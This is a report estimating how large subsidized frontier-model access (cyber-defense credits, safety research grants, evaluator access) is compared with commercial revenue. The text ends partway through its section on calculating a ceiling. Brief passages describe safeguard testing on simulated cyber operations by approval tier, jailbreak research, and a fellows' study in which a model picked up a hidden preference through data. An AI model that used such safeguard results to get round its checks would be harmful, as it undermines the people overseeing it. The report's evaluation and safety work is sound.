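# Scale of subsidized frontier model access compared with commercial AI usage

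## What subsidized access is and how to measure it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models and also give some of it away. Subsidized access is model use that people get free, or below the normal price, for work in AI safety, computer security or academic research.

A subsidy worth a large sum can still be small relative to a company's sales. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, pledged up to $100 million in free use of a restricted model to organizations that defend critical software in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement of April 7. The company's revenue from April through June was $11.555 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. At that rate, about $127 million a day, the whole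 pledge equals roughly 19 hours of sales, or 0.9% of the quarter's total.

The comparison is rough because "up to $100 million" is a ceiling, Anthropic set no end date for the program, and a dollar's worth of model use can cost the company much less than a dollar to supply. A better estimate would have to account for how developers price model use and what happens to a pledge after it is announced.

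### How developers sell model use

Developers meter most use in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. OpenAI estimates that a token is about four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. A business typically connects its software to a model through an API, an interface for sending requests, and pays for both input and output tokens. The list price is the published rate per million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a list price of $10 for input and $50 for output. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 for input and $20 for output.

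Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. Output costs more than input because the model writes an answer more slowly than it reads a prompt. It writes one token at a time, and each step uses scarce high-speed memory, as PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) explains. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, which counts as output.

In a worked example from Anthropic, an hour-long coding session on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens, which cost $0.20, and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.30. A fee of $0.08 for running time brings the bill to $0.58. If 40,000 of the input tokens repeat recently processed and stored text, Anthropic charges a small fraction of the input rate for them, and the bill falls to about $0.43. The average price per token (the blended price) therefore depends on the mix of input, repeated input and output.

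The list price also varies with the speed of service. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge half price for batch jobs, which don't need immediate results. The faster service described in OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* doubles the price of GPT-6 Astra to $20 and $100. Large customers also negotiate undisclosed discounts.

With a subscription, a person or an employer pays a flat monthly fee for each seat (one person's account), which has usage limits instead of a running bill. Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans cost $100 or $200. Sacra reports that Anthropic got 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from pay-per-use and 21% from subscriptions.

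### The forms a subsidy takes

The most common form of subsidized access in announcements is the usage credit, a dollar allowance that the recipient can spend only on the issuer's own models. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a program that gives API credits to people who study AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. How much work a credit buys depends on the model. If the prompts are short, $1,000 covers 10 billion input tokens on Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model. On Claude Mythos Preview, the Glasswing model, it would cover 40 million at the price Anthropic set for use after the credits end. A credit also buys more when prices fall. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists input at $8 per million tokens, where the previous version cost $10, and output at $40 instead of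 $50, so the same credit buys 25% more.

Discounts are harder to trace. Anthropic's pricing page mentions that academic and research discounts "might be available" and gives no rates.

Free accounts have no stated dollar value. In July 2026 OpenAI began a program of free accounts for academic scientists, mathematicians and engineers. According to OpenAI's *Free frontier model access for 100,000 researchers*, it starts with 10,000 people and expands to 100,000 through 2027. An outsider can value each account at the price of a comparable paid plan, but this method assigns the same value to a heavy user and someone who logs in twice a year.

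Early or restricted access is valuable to the people who get it, and announcements often combine it with credits, but it isn't necessarily a subsidy. OpenAI, for example, charges approved business customers more for two restricted models than for GPT-6 Astra. Its rate card lists Daybreak Red, for cybersecurity users, at $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for life-science organizations, at $15 and $75.

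Developers also give cash, which belongs in the total only if the recipient spends it on model use. Even then it is easy to miscount, because a grant that returns to the donor as API fees can appear as revenue. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source software organizations alongside the Glasswing credits, to help maintainers respond to the new security threats. The total excludes that money because nothing in the announcement links it to buying tokens.

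### From a pledge to a value

A subsidy passes through three stages. The developer pledges a total, which is the figure most headlines report. It then awards parts of that total to named recipients, who use some of what they receive.

Suppose a developer announces $1,000 in credits for safety research. It finds one suitable applicant, a doctoral student, and awards her $800. She runs her experiments, finishes the paper and has used $500 of the credits when they expire. Without the program, she would have spent $200 of her own research budget on the same models and run fewer experiments.

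The amounts are invented, but the setting is realistic. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits that last 12 months, and the *Researcher Access Program FAQ* says OpenAI issues them to a particular account. Under Anthropic's terms, promotional credits expire after 90 days unless the offer gives another date, though these credits are marketing offers to paying subscribers, not research grants. Holders cannot transfer them or exchange them for cash, and normally lose them if they cancel their subscription.

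The student's $500 of model use can be valued in three ways. The first is the list price, $500. The second is the serving cost, meaning what the developer spends to run the model for her. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion. That is 14.6 cents per dollar of sales, so her $500 of use would cost the developer $73 to serve. The third is the $200 she would have paid without the subsidy, which is also the revenue the developer gave up. The other $300 of use went to research that would not otherwise have happened.

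| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged | $1,000 |
| Awarded | $800 |
| Used, at list price | $500 |
| Used, at what the recipient would have paid | $200 |
| Used, at serving cost | $73 |

The serving-cost figure is the least stable of these. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.02 billion to serve customers who paid $1.16 billion, or 88 cents per dollar. At that rate, the student's $500 would have cost the company about $440. The ratio is an average over all of Anthropic's sales, including discounted ones, and a particular model may cost more or less to run. The figure could also understate the true cost because, according to its filing, Anthropic has consistently had more demand than computing capacity. If a free request takes the place of a paid one, the true cost is the lost sale, which could be close to list price.

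Estimates of what a recipient would have paid without the subsidy are usually guesses, but the type of recipient can inform them. OpenAI writes that it is especially interested in subsidizing researchers "with limited financial and institutional resources", who would presumably have bought little access. A large company might have bought nearly all the access it received.

### The subsidized share

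The measure that puts all this next to commercial use is the subsidized share:

**Subsidized share in dollars = value of subsidized use in a period ÷ revenue from selling model use in the same period**

**Subsidized share in tokens = subsidized tokens in a period ÷ commercial tokens in the same period**

If a developer gives researchers $5 million of free use in a quarter and sells $1 billion of use to customers, the free share is 0.5% in dollars. If the free use came to 1 trillion tokens and the paid use to 1,000 trillion, the share is 0.1% in tokens. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the researchers used models that cost five times as much per token as those the average customer used.

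The numerator and denominator of the dollar formula should value usage the same way. Revenue is what customers paid, so the closest match is subsidized use at list price, which slightly overstates the share because some customers pay less than list. The serving cost of subsidized use should instead be divided by the serving cost of commercial use. Dividing it by revenue would make the share almost seven times smaller at Anthropic's 2026 ratio, even though the company gave away the same amount.

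Token counts avoid the problem of prices, but they depend on how each model splits text into tokens. Anthropic's newer models produce about 30% more tokens from the same passage than its older ones, so a comparison that mixes generations can shift by that much even if the amount of work is the same.

Most of the avoidable errors come from comparing amounts that cover different periods. If a developer with steady revenue of $5 billion a quarter pledges $120 million over three years, dividing the whole pledge by one quarter's revenue gives 2.4%. But the pledge covers twelve quarters, so if it is spent evenly, it comes to $10 million a quarter, or 0.2% of revenue.

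Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.731 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.555 billion in the second and $16.956 billion in the third. Glasswing's $100 million equals 2.1% of first-quarter revenue and 0.6% of third-quarter revenue. If the recipients had spent all of it between April and September, it would equal 0.35% of revenue for those six months. These figures are recognized revenue, meaning sales booked for a past period. A run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year, can't be used in their place.

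Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) dates the program's launch to late July 2026, 17 months before the end of 2027. Multiplying 100,000 seats by 17 months would overstate the access provided, because it would count accounts before OpenAI had opened them.

### What counts and what does not

In hard cases, access counts as subsidized if the user pays less than the normal price and the developer gave the reduction for safety, security or academic research. The recipient's wealth doesn't matter, because outsiders can read a program's rules but can seldom find out what a recipient could have afforded.

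JPMorganChase, one of the largest banks in the United States, is a launch partner of Project Glasswing and uses Mythos Preview for defensive security work. Its use counts as subsidized while credits pay for it. Afterward, Anthropic charges participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and the bank becomes a commercial customer doing the same work. A bank this large arguably doesn't need the help, so the credits may have bought little extra security work, but that does not change how much use Anthropic gave away.

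A biologist's free account counts as subsidized access if it came through a research program. This includes OpenAI's free seats and the API credits that Anthropic (2026) offers scientists through its AI for Science program, which favors biology. The work may be unrelated to AI safety, so a total that includes academic science is a poor measure of support for safety research unless it lists the two separately.

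The same biologist using the free version of a chatbot does not count, because anyone can open a free account for any purpose. Excluding free accounts lowers the total considerably. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026, more than six times the Glasswing pledge, even at serving cost rather than list price. Promotional credits and the monthly API credits, worth $100 or $200, that Anthropic bundles with its Max and Ultra subscriptions are also excluded, because they are ways of selling.

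A developer's own safety staff may use its models more than any outside group does, but their use does not count as subsidized access either, because the developer is not giving access to an outside party or charging a price it could reduce. Outsiders also could not separate out the safety team's share at Anthropic, which records internal use under research and development, together with training.

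A safety nonprofit that pays full price gets no subsidy. Its payments count as revenue, in the denominator, even when a charitable foundation pays the bill. If the developer supplied the money, the payments count as a subsidy, in the numerator, and must be subtracted from revenue.

Low prices for everyone are the least clear case. PitchBook points out that a seller can cut prices because its operating costs have fallen or because it has chosen to take a loss, and that the price list looks the same either way. Researchers benefit from these cuts as all customers do, but the lower price is then the normal price, so their savings don't count as subsidized access.

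## Credits pledged to cyber defenders

The largest announced subsidies are for cyber defense, the work of finding and fixing weaknesses in software before attackers use them. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic made seven such pledges with a dollar figure, totaling $1.186 billion. One OpenAI pledge, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, accounts for $1 billion of that, and OpenAI has given two different descriptions of what the money pays for. Only $185 million is unambiguously a pledge of credits.

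Recent models are good at finding security flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders. Both companies therefore block some security work on their public models and relax the blocks for defenders they have vetted. Their announcements tend to present this access and the credits together, but only the credits are a subsidy.

### Grants to security teams

OpenAI started its Cybersecurity Grant Program with $1 million, to give out in increments of $10,000 as API credits, direct funding or equivalents. That was enough for 100 grants of $10,000, and some of the money could have gone to things other than model use.

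OpenAI enlarged the program on February 5, 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says the company was "committing $10 million in API credits" to teams with a record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The pledge is easy to interpret because it is entirely in credits and isn't qualified by "up to". But OpenAI gave no end date or size for individual grants, so the figure can't be converted into an annual amount.

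Ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first four recipients, Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits, and repeated the $10 million figure. Socket then described the program as "a new initiative that commits $10 million in API credits". Someone collecting pledges from news coverage could easily count the same pledge twice, as $10 million in February and another $10 million in April.

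The April announcement also lists 17 companies, including Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and NVIDIA, that had signed up for Trusted Access for Cyber, an OpenAI program that reduces restrictions for vetted users. OpenAI does not describe these companies as receiving credits, so their use does not belong in the subsidy total.

The grant recipients are security firms, and at least some of them use the models in their regular business. Socket runs OpenAI's models in the system that checks software packages for malicious code. Semgrep (2026) says its grant will fund advances in application security. The announcements don't contain enough detail to tell whether credits like these pay for extra work that protects everyone or cover a bill the firm would have paid anyway.

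### Project Glasswing

Anthropic made its largest pledge on April 7, 2026, when it announced Project Glasswing and offered "up to $100M in usage credits" for Claude Mythos Preview. Later in the announcement, Anthropic refers to its "commitment of $100M in model usage credits", without "up to", but it is safer to treat the sum as a ceiling.

The credits were to cover "substantial usage throughout this research preview", which had no stated end date. They applied to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners ranged from some of the world's richest companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic did not publish how much each partner could spend.

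Anthropic donated $4 million in cash alongside the credits. Of that, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

In June Anthropic expanded the project from about 50 organizations to about 200 but announced no more credits, so the growth in membership is not evidence of a larger subsidy. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new organizations as based in more than 15 countries, with many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. An even split of the $100 million in credits would have given each of the first 50 partners $2 million, or each of the 200 partners $500,000. The real split was probably uneven, and the newcomers may have received few credits or none.

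The dollar value of the credits is also uncertain. Anthropic set a price for Mythos Preview only for participants' use after the preview, and did not say at what rate it would deduct credits before then. Nobody outside the program could buy the model, so no ordinary customer tested whether it was worth the price.

On October 6 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes restrictions for approved security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that existing members keep the models they already use and move to the least restricted of three tiers. Anthropic's notice covers access to models, including the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, but not what happens to any unspent credits for Mythos Preview.

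Approved access can matter more to a defender than credits, because credits don't get an unapproved user past a model's safeguards. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 10 simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. For a user without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest tier of approval, four attempts succeeded. With the middle tier, which is for teams that test defenses by simulating attacks, the safeguards blocked none of the attempts and the model completed 34.

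### Anthropic's credits for governments and open-source projects

Anthropic has made two smaller pledges. In June 2026 it offered state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States up to $15 million in credits, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, enough for 150 governments at that maximum. The company may add places for large local bodies, such as port authorities and water districts. California and Texas joined at the start, and further groups were to follow through the summer.

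The credits are unlikely to be double counted, because they work on Anthropic's publicly available models and the company told StateScoop that the program is distinct from Glasswing. The $15 million covers only the credits, not the weekly training and technical support that participants also get. StateScoop notes that state and local governments were trying to fill gaps left by canceled federal cybersecurity funding, so many recipients are probably short of money and would have bought little of this access themselves.

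Two months later Anthropic created the Defender Advantage Fund, which it says "will provide $35 million in credits" to organizations that help open-source maintainers. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives three purposes for the grants: patching flaws in widely used projects, automating the search for flaws, and making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants and gave no deadline for awarding the rest.

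The fund is in addition to the Glasswing pledge, although some organizations may benefit from both. Together, the fund, Glasswing and the government program bring Anthropic's pledged credits for cyber defense to $150 million.

### What OpenAI's $1 billion covers

Before its biggest pledge, OpenAI made a far smaller one after attacks on US water systems. It offered the affected utilities and states up to $1 million worth of free API credits, technical support and access to Daybreak, its service for approved cyber defenders. Because the total included technical support, not all of it was model use. One Daybreak tier, Daybreak Blue, uses OpenAI's mainline models for common defensive work, and another, Daybreak Red, offers specialized models for more sensitive tasks.

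On September 3, 2026, the company announced a pledge a thousand times as large. The summary at the top of OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) lists "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access, training, technical support, and partnerships", but the section that sets out the commitment lists only "$1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access". If the summary's wording is the accurate one, an unknown part of the billion is staff time and payments or services to partners rather than model access.

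Press reports differ on what the $1 billion covers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* describes it as credit against OpenAI's own products. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* also includes training and technical support. OpenAI's announcement uses the broader wording twice more, and the company repeated it a week later, so it is safer to rely on.

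The word "subsidized" also leaves the size of the discount unclear. OpenAI called the water credits "no-cost" but did not use that term for the $1 billion, and The Next Web points out that the company hasn't said how much of a discount the $1 billion represents. Suppose a town pays half price for Daybreak use that lists at $20,000, so the subsidy is $10,000. If OpenAI counts the full $20,000 toward its pledge, then $1 billion of use on the same terms includes only $500 million of subsidy, and recipients pay the other $500 million. OpenAI has an application form for "Daybreak access credits", which suggests that at least some recipients will get credits and not just a lower price.

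OpenAI's pledge is for defenders with limited resources, including water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI began with the United States and planned to add partner countries within weeks. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest does not guarantee eligibility or funding.

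OpenAI aims for recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027, which would take about $5.5 million a day. If each recipient got $100,000, the most that Anthropic offers a small government, OpenAI would need 10,000 recipients. When it made the pledge, about 2,000 organizations and workspaces had approval to use Daybreak, including cybersecurity companies and law enforcement agencies that may not qualify for the subsidy.

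Small organizations may also struggle to use what they receive. The Next Web argues that a better scanner doesn't give a rural water authority with two engineers any more staff to read the results. OpenAI has tried to address this with training, including a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports public-sector security teams. The Next Web says the pilot covers more than 40 states, but this appears to be a misreading, because the 40 states in OpenAI's announcement are those represented at a meeting of utilities. Help Net Security notes that OpenAI has not said how many organizations are in the pilot's first group.

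Two later offers may be part of the billion. On September 10 OpenAI and the US General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, announced an agreement that runs from October 2026 through December 2028. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified government body can use Daybreak Blue at half the standard commercial price, but Daybreak Red stays at full price. The agreement also halves the price of ordinary government use, but that discount is for public administration in general and doesn't count as subsidized access.

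OpenAI wrote that the September 10 agreement "builds upon" the $1 billion commitment, which could mean that the discounts are in addition to the $1 billion or are one way of spending it. The periods only partly match, since the agreement lasts 27 months and OpenAI wants recipients to use the $1 billion within six. A city could plausibly qualify for both, which would make its usage easy to count twice.

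The second offer came on December 1, when OpenAI announced "up to $25 million in OpenAI-funded AWS credits". Customers can spend the credits on Daybreak models that run on AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. Each eligible customer can receive $50,000, so the full $25 million would be enough for 500 customers. The credits expire on March 31, 2027.

Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI und AWS* reports that the eligible industries include healthcare, financial services, transport, water and energy. OpenAI checks each applicant separately and requires a joint workshop with AWS. Unlike the September pledge, OpenAI's description of this offer defines recipients by industry and doesn't mention limited resources, so a large hospital group or bank might qualify.

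The $25 million overlaps considerably with the $1 billion. Both offers subsidize Daybreak for essential services until March 2027. The $25 million could well be part of how OpenAI is delivering its earlier pledge, but the December announcement doesn't mention the $1 billion. OpenAI funds the credits, so they also shouldn't be counted again as a gift from Amazon.

### Free services without a price

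Some help comes as a finished service with no stated dollar value. On October 8 Anthropic (2026) launched the Cyber Mission, which it calls a long-term commitment to securing the systems everyone depends on. The mission includes OSS Scanner, which searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Enrolled projects get periodic scans by the company's strongest models "at no cost", according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

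The scanner counts as subsidized access because outside projects receive the results of model use for free, even though Anthropic runs the model. It favors established projects that are critical to infrastructure and user security. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says new projects typically don't qualify.

An outsider could in principle estimate the value of Anthropic's free scans from a similar paid product, Claude Security, which charges business customers for the tokens each scan uses. The missing figures are the number of tokens in a typical free scan and the number of scans. Anthropic hasn't fixed the number of scans. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that the frequency of repeat scans will depend on demand and on how widely people use a project. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos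 de software* (2026) cites 116 requests to join by the time of the announcement, an early sign of demand.

Infobae, citing the technology site SiliconANGLE, reports that the Defender Advantage Fund keeps the scanner free for maintainers. If so, the $35 million that Anthropic pledged in August already covers the scanner's cost, and a separate estimate would add nothing to the total. Anthropic would also be using part of a fund it introduced as credits for outside organizations to pay for scans it runs itself.

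The other part of the Cyber Mission, the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, brings models, on-site engineers and threat research to the defenders of systems such as power grids. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source* lists 11 initial partners, including Accenture, Deloitte, PwC and Hitachi. The program works through such companies because infrastructure operators rely on a small number of suppliers to install fixes. This description doesn't establish that the program is a subsidy, since the developer could still be charging for the models.

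OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project for open-source maintainers, run jointly with Trail of Bits, in which security engineers review the models' findings and help fix the problems. Trail of Bits also received credits from the Cybersecurity Grant Program. If it uses those credits on this project, valuing the project separately would count the same use twice.

Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* mentions that Google has offered open-source projects a free scanner, OSS-Fuzz, since 2016. OSS-Fuzz works mainly by feeding programs random data until something breaks, which takes computing power but doesn't require a frontier model, so it is not a close equivalent of model credits. Google and Microsoft are both partners in Glasswing and could receive Anthropic's credits. The totals below cover only OpenAI and Anthropic,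 and exclude any credits that Google or Microsoft give defenders for their own models.

### Adding up the pledges

The table lists the seven pledges with a dollar figure and two offers without one.

| Announced in 2026 | Offer | Amount | Period | What the amount covers | Possible double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI, Cybersecurity Grant Program | $10 million | No end date | API credits | **Yes:** OpenAI repeated the figure in April |
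| April 7 | Anthropic, Project Glasswing | Up to $100 million | Research preview, no end date | Credits for Mythos Preview | **Yes:** the June expansion brought no new sum |
| June | Anthropic, state and local governments | Up to $15 million | Groups admitted through the summer | Credits | Unlikely |
| By early September | OpenAI, water systems | Up to $1 million | No end date | Credits, access and technical help | Unlikely: OpenAI offered it before the $1 billion |
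| August 21 | Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million | No end date | Credits | **Yes:** may also pay for OSS Scanner |
| September 3 | OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion | Six-month target | Subsidized access, probably also training, support and partnerships | **Yes:** may include the next two OpenAI offers |
| September 10 | OpenAI, half-price Daybreak Blue for governments | No total | October 2026 to December 2028 | Discount on use | **Yes:** may be part of the $1 billion |
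| October 8 | Anthropic, OSS Scanner | No total | No end date | Free scans | **Yes:** may be part of the $35 million |
| December 1 | OpenAI with AWS | Up to $25 million | Expires March 31, 2027 | AWS credits for Daybreak models | **Yes:** may be part of the $1 billion |

If the $1 billion already includes the AWS credits, the total falls from $1.186 billion to $1.161 billion. That $25 million difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the $1 billion itself. Without the two OpenAI pledges that combine model use with other help, the total is $185 million, including $140 million in pledges worded as "up to" a given amount.

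The choice also affects which company appears more generous. OpenAI has pledged a total of $1.036 billion and Anthropic $150 million. If we count only sums that consist entirely of credits, Anthropic leads by $150 million to $35 million. But OpenAI would overtake it if just 12% of its $1 billion pledge subsidized model use, and the true proportion is probably much higher, since every version of the pledge lists access first.

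The number of organizations, like the dollar amount, is hard to total. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies, are partners in both Glasswing and Anthropic's infrastructure program, and both signed up for OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Adding the membership lists together would count each company three times.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have commercial reasons to announce large figures. The Next Web observes that OpenAI's program places its models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking, and that both companies were preparing to go public at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* notes that Anthropic sells a security product against the kind of threat that Glasswing publicizes. Until the companies report what they awarded and what recipients used, these motives are a reason to treat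 the pledged amounts as upper limits, though not to assume the pledges are false.

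## Free access for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic also support outside research on AI safety, but with much smaller grants than those for cyber defense. The usual grant is $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic gives its full-time fellows about $15,000 a month for computing. The companies' program pages list who can apply and how much each person gets, but not how many people receive a grant. Multiplying the amounts in the rules by the numbers of recipients assumed below gives a ceiling of $9.5 million a year for both companies' research programs. This excludes free access for organizations that test the models, which could be worth just as much.

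### Credits for individual projects

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program awards grants of $1,000 in credits, which work only on OpenAI's publicly available models. OpenAI reviews applications every March, June, September and December. Applicants must hold a position at a university or other research organization, or belong to a nonprofit that does research.

The $1,000 limit applies to each award, so an estimate should count awards rather than people. OpenAI won't add to an existing grant, but researchers who need more credits, or whose credits expired before they spent them, can apply again and describe their progress so far.

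OpenAI's list of research topics includes alignment, robustness and misuse. It also includes topics that have little to do with safety in the narrow sense, such as fairness, the effects of AI on society, and what AI developers can learn from philosophy and cognitive science.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program covers only the safety and alignment topics that the company considers a high priority. Anthropic normally gives successful applicants $1,000 in credits and approves more in "rare special cases". A research group can apply through a single account and share the credits among its members.

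Anthropic receives thousands of applications for free credits a month, and sometimes thousands in a week. These numbers are weak evidence of how much safety research is waiting for funding, because free credits also attract people with no research to do. OpenAI checks applicants and their institutions partly to prevent fraud.

Restrictions make $1,000 in credits less valuable for some kinds of research. Recipients of credits from either company must follow its normal usage policies, so a researcher who deliberately provokes harmful answers risks losing access. Anthropic considers exemptions for people who already work closely with one of its employees. It sends researchers who study jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to a separate program that pays for reports of weaknesses. Its credits don't cover fine-tuning (training an existing model further) or any model that isn't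 public.

Anthropic sometimes lets researchers use models it has retired. It charges the standard price for them, so this is special access without a subsidy.

### Compute for fellows

Fellowships pay people to do research full time for a few months, with a computing budget far larger than a $1,000 grant. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot program for outside researchers that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows get a stipend, mentoring, API credits and other computing support, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

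OpenAI's announcement gives neither the number of fellows nor the value of the credits. A reasonable guess for the value is $15,000 a month, which is what Anthropic offers in a similar program. Constellation, the research center in Berkeley, California, where OpenAI's fellows can work, budgets about the same amount for each fellow who does empirical research in its own similar program, Astra.

Anthropic gives members of its Fellows Program the same amount, about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows work for four months, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, so each can spend about $60,000 in total. That is nearly as much as a fellow earns over the same period, a little over $65,000 according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*.

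Only part of the $60,000 is likely to pay for Claude. Anthropic tells applicants that they will mainly use outside infrastructure, such as open-source models and public APIs. Some projects also need computing power for training, as well as tokens. In one, fellows trained a "student" model on sequences of numbers generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The student picked up the preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection to owls.

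The subsidy total should include any Claude tokens a fellow buys with her allowance, but not money she spends renting processors to run an open-source model.

The program has also expanded beyond safety. Built In lists five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and developers use it to make models both more capable and safer. Counting every fellow would therefore overstate support for safety research.

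Constellation's own budget is a developer subsidy only if a developer funds it. The same applies to money that reaches researchers through government-backed funds, such as the UK's Alignment Project.

### Free access for evaluators

Outside evaluators test whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in ways its developer didn't intend. They often run long tasks many times, so they can need far more than a $1,000 grant. Some also test models before release, when access isn't for sale.

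METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of the most advanced AI systems. It does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from the employees of frontier developers, but it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens.

METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several developers give METR ongoing free access for research, even when it isn't doing a particular evaluation.

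A theft gives a rare indication of what this access is worth. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's API keys, the codes that let software use an account, as METR (2026) disclosed in August. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 of credits that a developer had supplied for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The thieves' use can't be scaled up to estimate what METR itself uses in a year, but it shows that the free access one developer gave one evaluator allowed at least $600,000 of use, as much as 600 standard research grants.

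Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, instead generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It doesn't accept grants or investments from organizations whose models it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A gift of research credits from a client would arguably break that rule.

If a developer pays Apollo for a test and also supplies the tokens, the tokens are part of the cost of a service the developer is buying. They technically count as subsidized access, because an outside group is using the model for safety work without paying for it, but a careful total would list them separately from research grants.

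OpenAI has also invited individual safety researchers to try models before release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that they build new tests or give controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause serious harm. Applications closed on January 10, 2025. OpenAI put no dollar value on the access, and an unreleased model has no list price to calculate one from.

OpenAI also says in its invitation that the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes take part in its testing, but it doesn't say who pays for the tokens. Anthropic limits access to unreleased models to a small number of testing partners, and this access is separate from the $1,000 grants.

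### What the EU code requires

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit in writing to give evaluators free access. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one that covers evaluators.

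The main provision, Measure 3.5, applies to models already on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers will provide "an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to the most capable version of the model. They must also provide access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the reasoning each version writes before it answers. The commitment doesn't apply to a model no riskier than one the developer has already assessed.

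This access is better than what a research grant buys, because it includes a version of the model that lacks the usual safeguards and isn't available to ordinary customers. Its dollar value is also hard to estimate, because the code sets no minimum number of evaluators, tokens or dollars, and its glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". One developer could give three evaluators $5,000 of use each, another could give 20 evaluators $500,000 each, and both could claim to have complied.

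The code has separate rules for a developer's risk assessment before release. Outside evaluators must take part in the testing unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one, or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer must give them "adequate compute budgets", including enough for long tests, parallel runs and repeats. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

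The word "free" does not appear in these rules. A developer that provides a computing budget presumably pays for it, but could do so through a contract like Apollo's instead of by giving away tokens.

The code also requires evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer. Because it requires free access too, its drafters evidently did not think that free tokens alone make an evaluator dependent. METR makes the same distinction by accepting tokens but refusing money. The distinction is imperfect, though, because an evaluator that relies on free tokens for its everyday research would be worse off if a developer withdrew them.

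The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has therefore had only four months to challenge a developer's idea of what is adequate.

### Calculating a ceiling

Two formulas turn the program rules into dollar amounts:

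**Ceiling for research credits = number of awards × maximum award**

**Ceiling for fellowships = number of fellows × monthly allowance × number of months**

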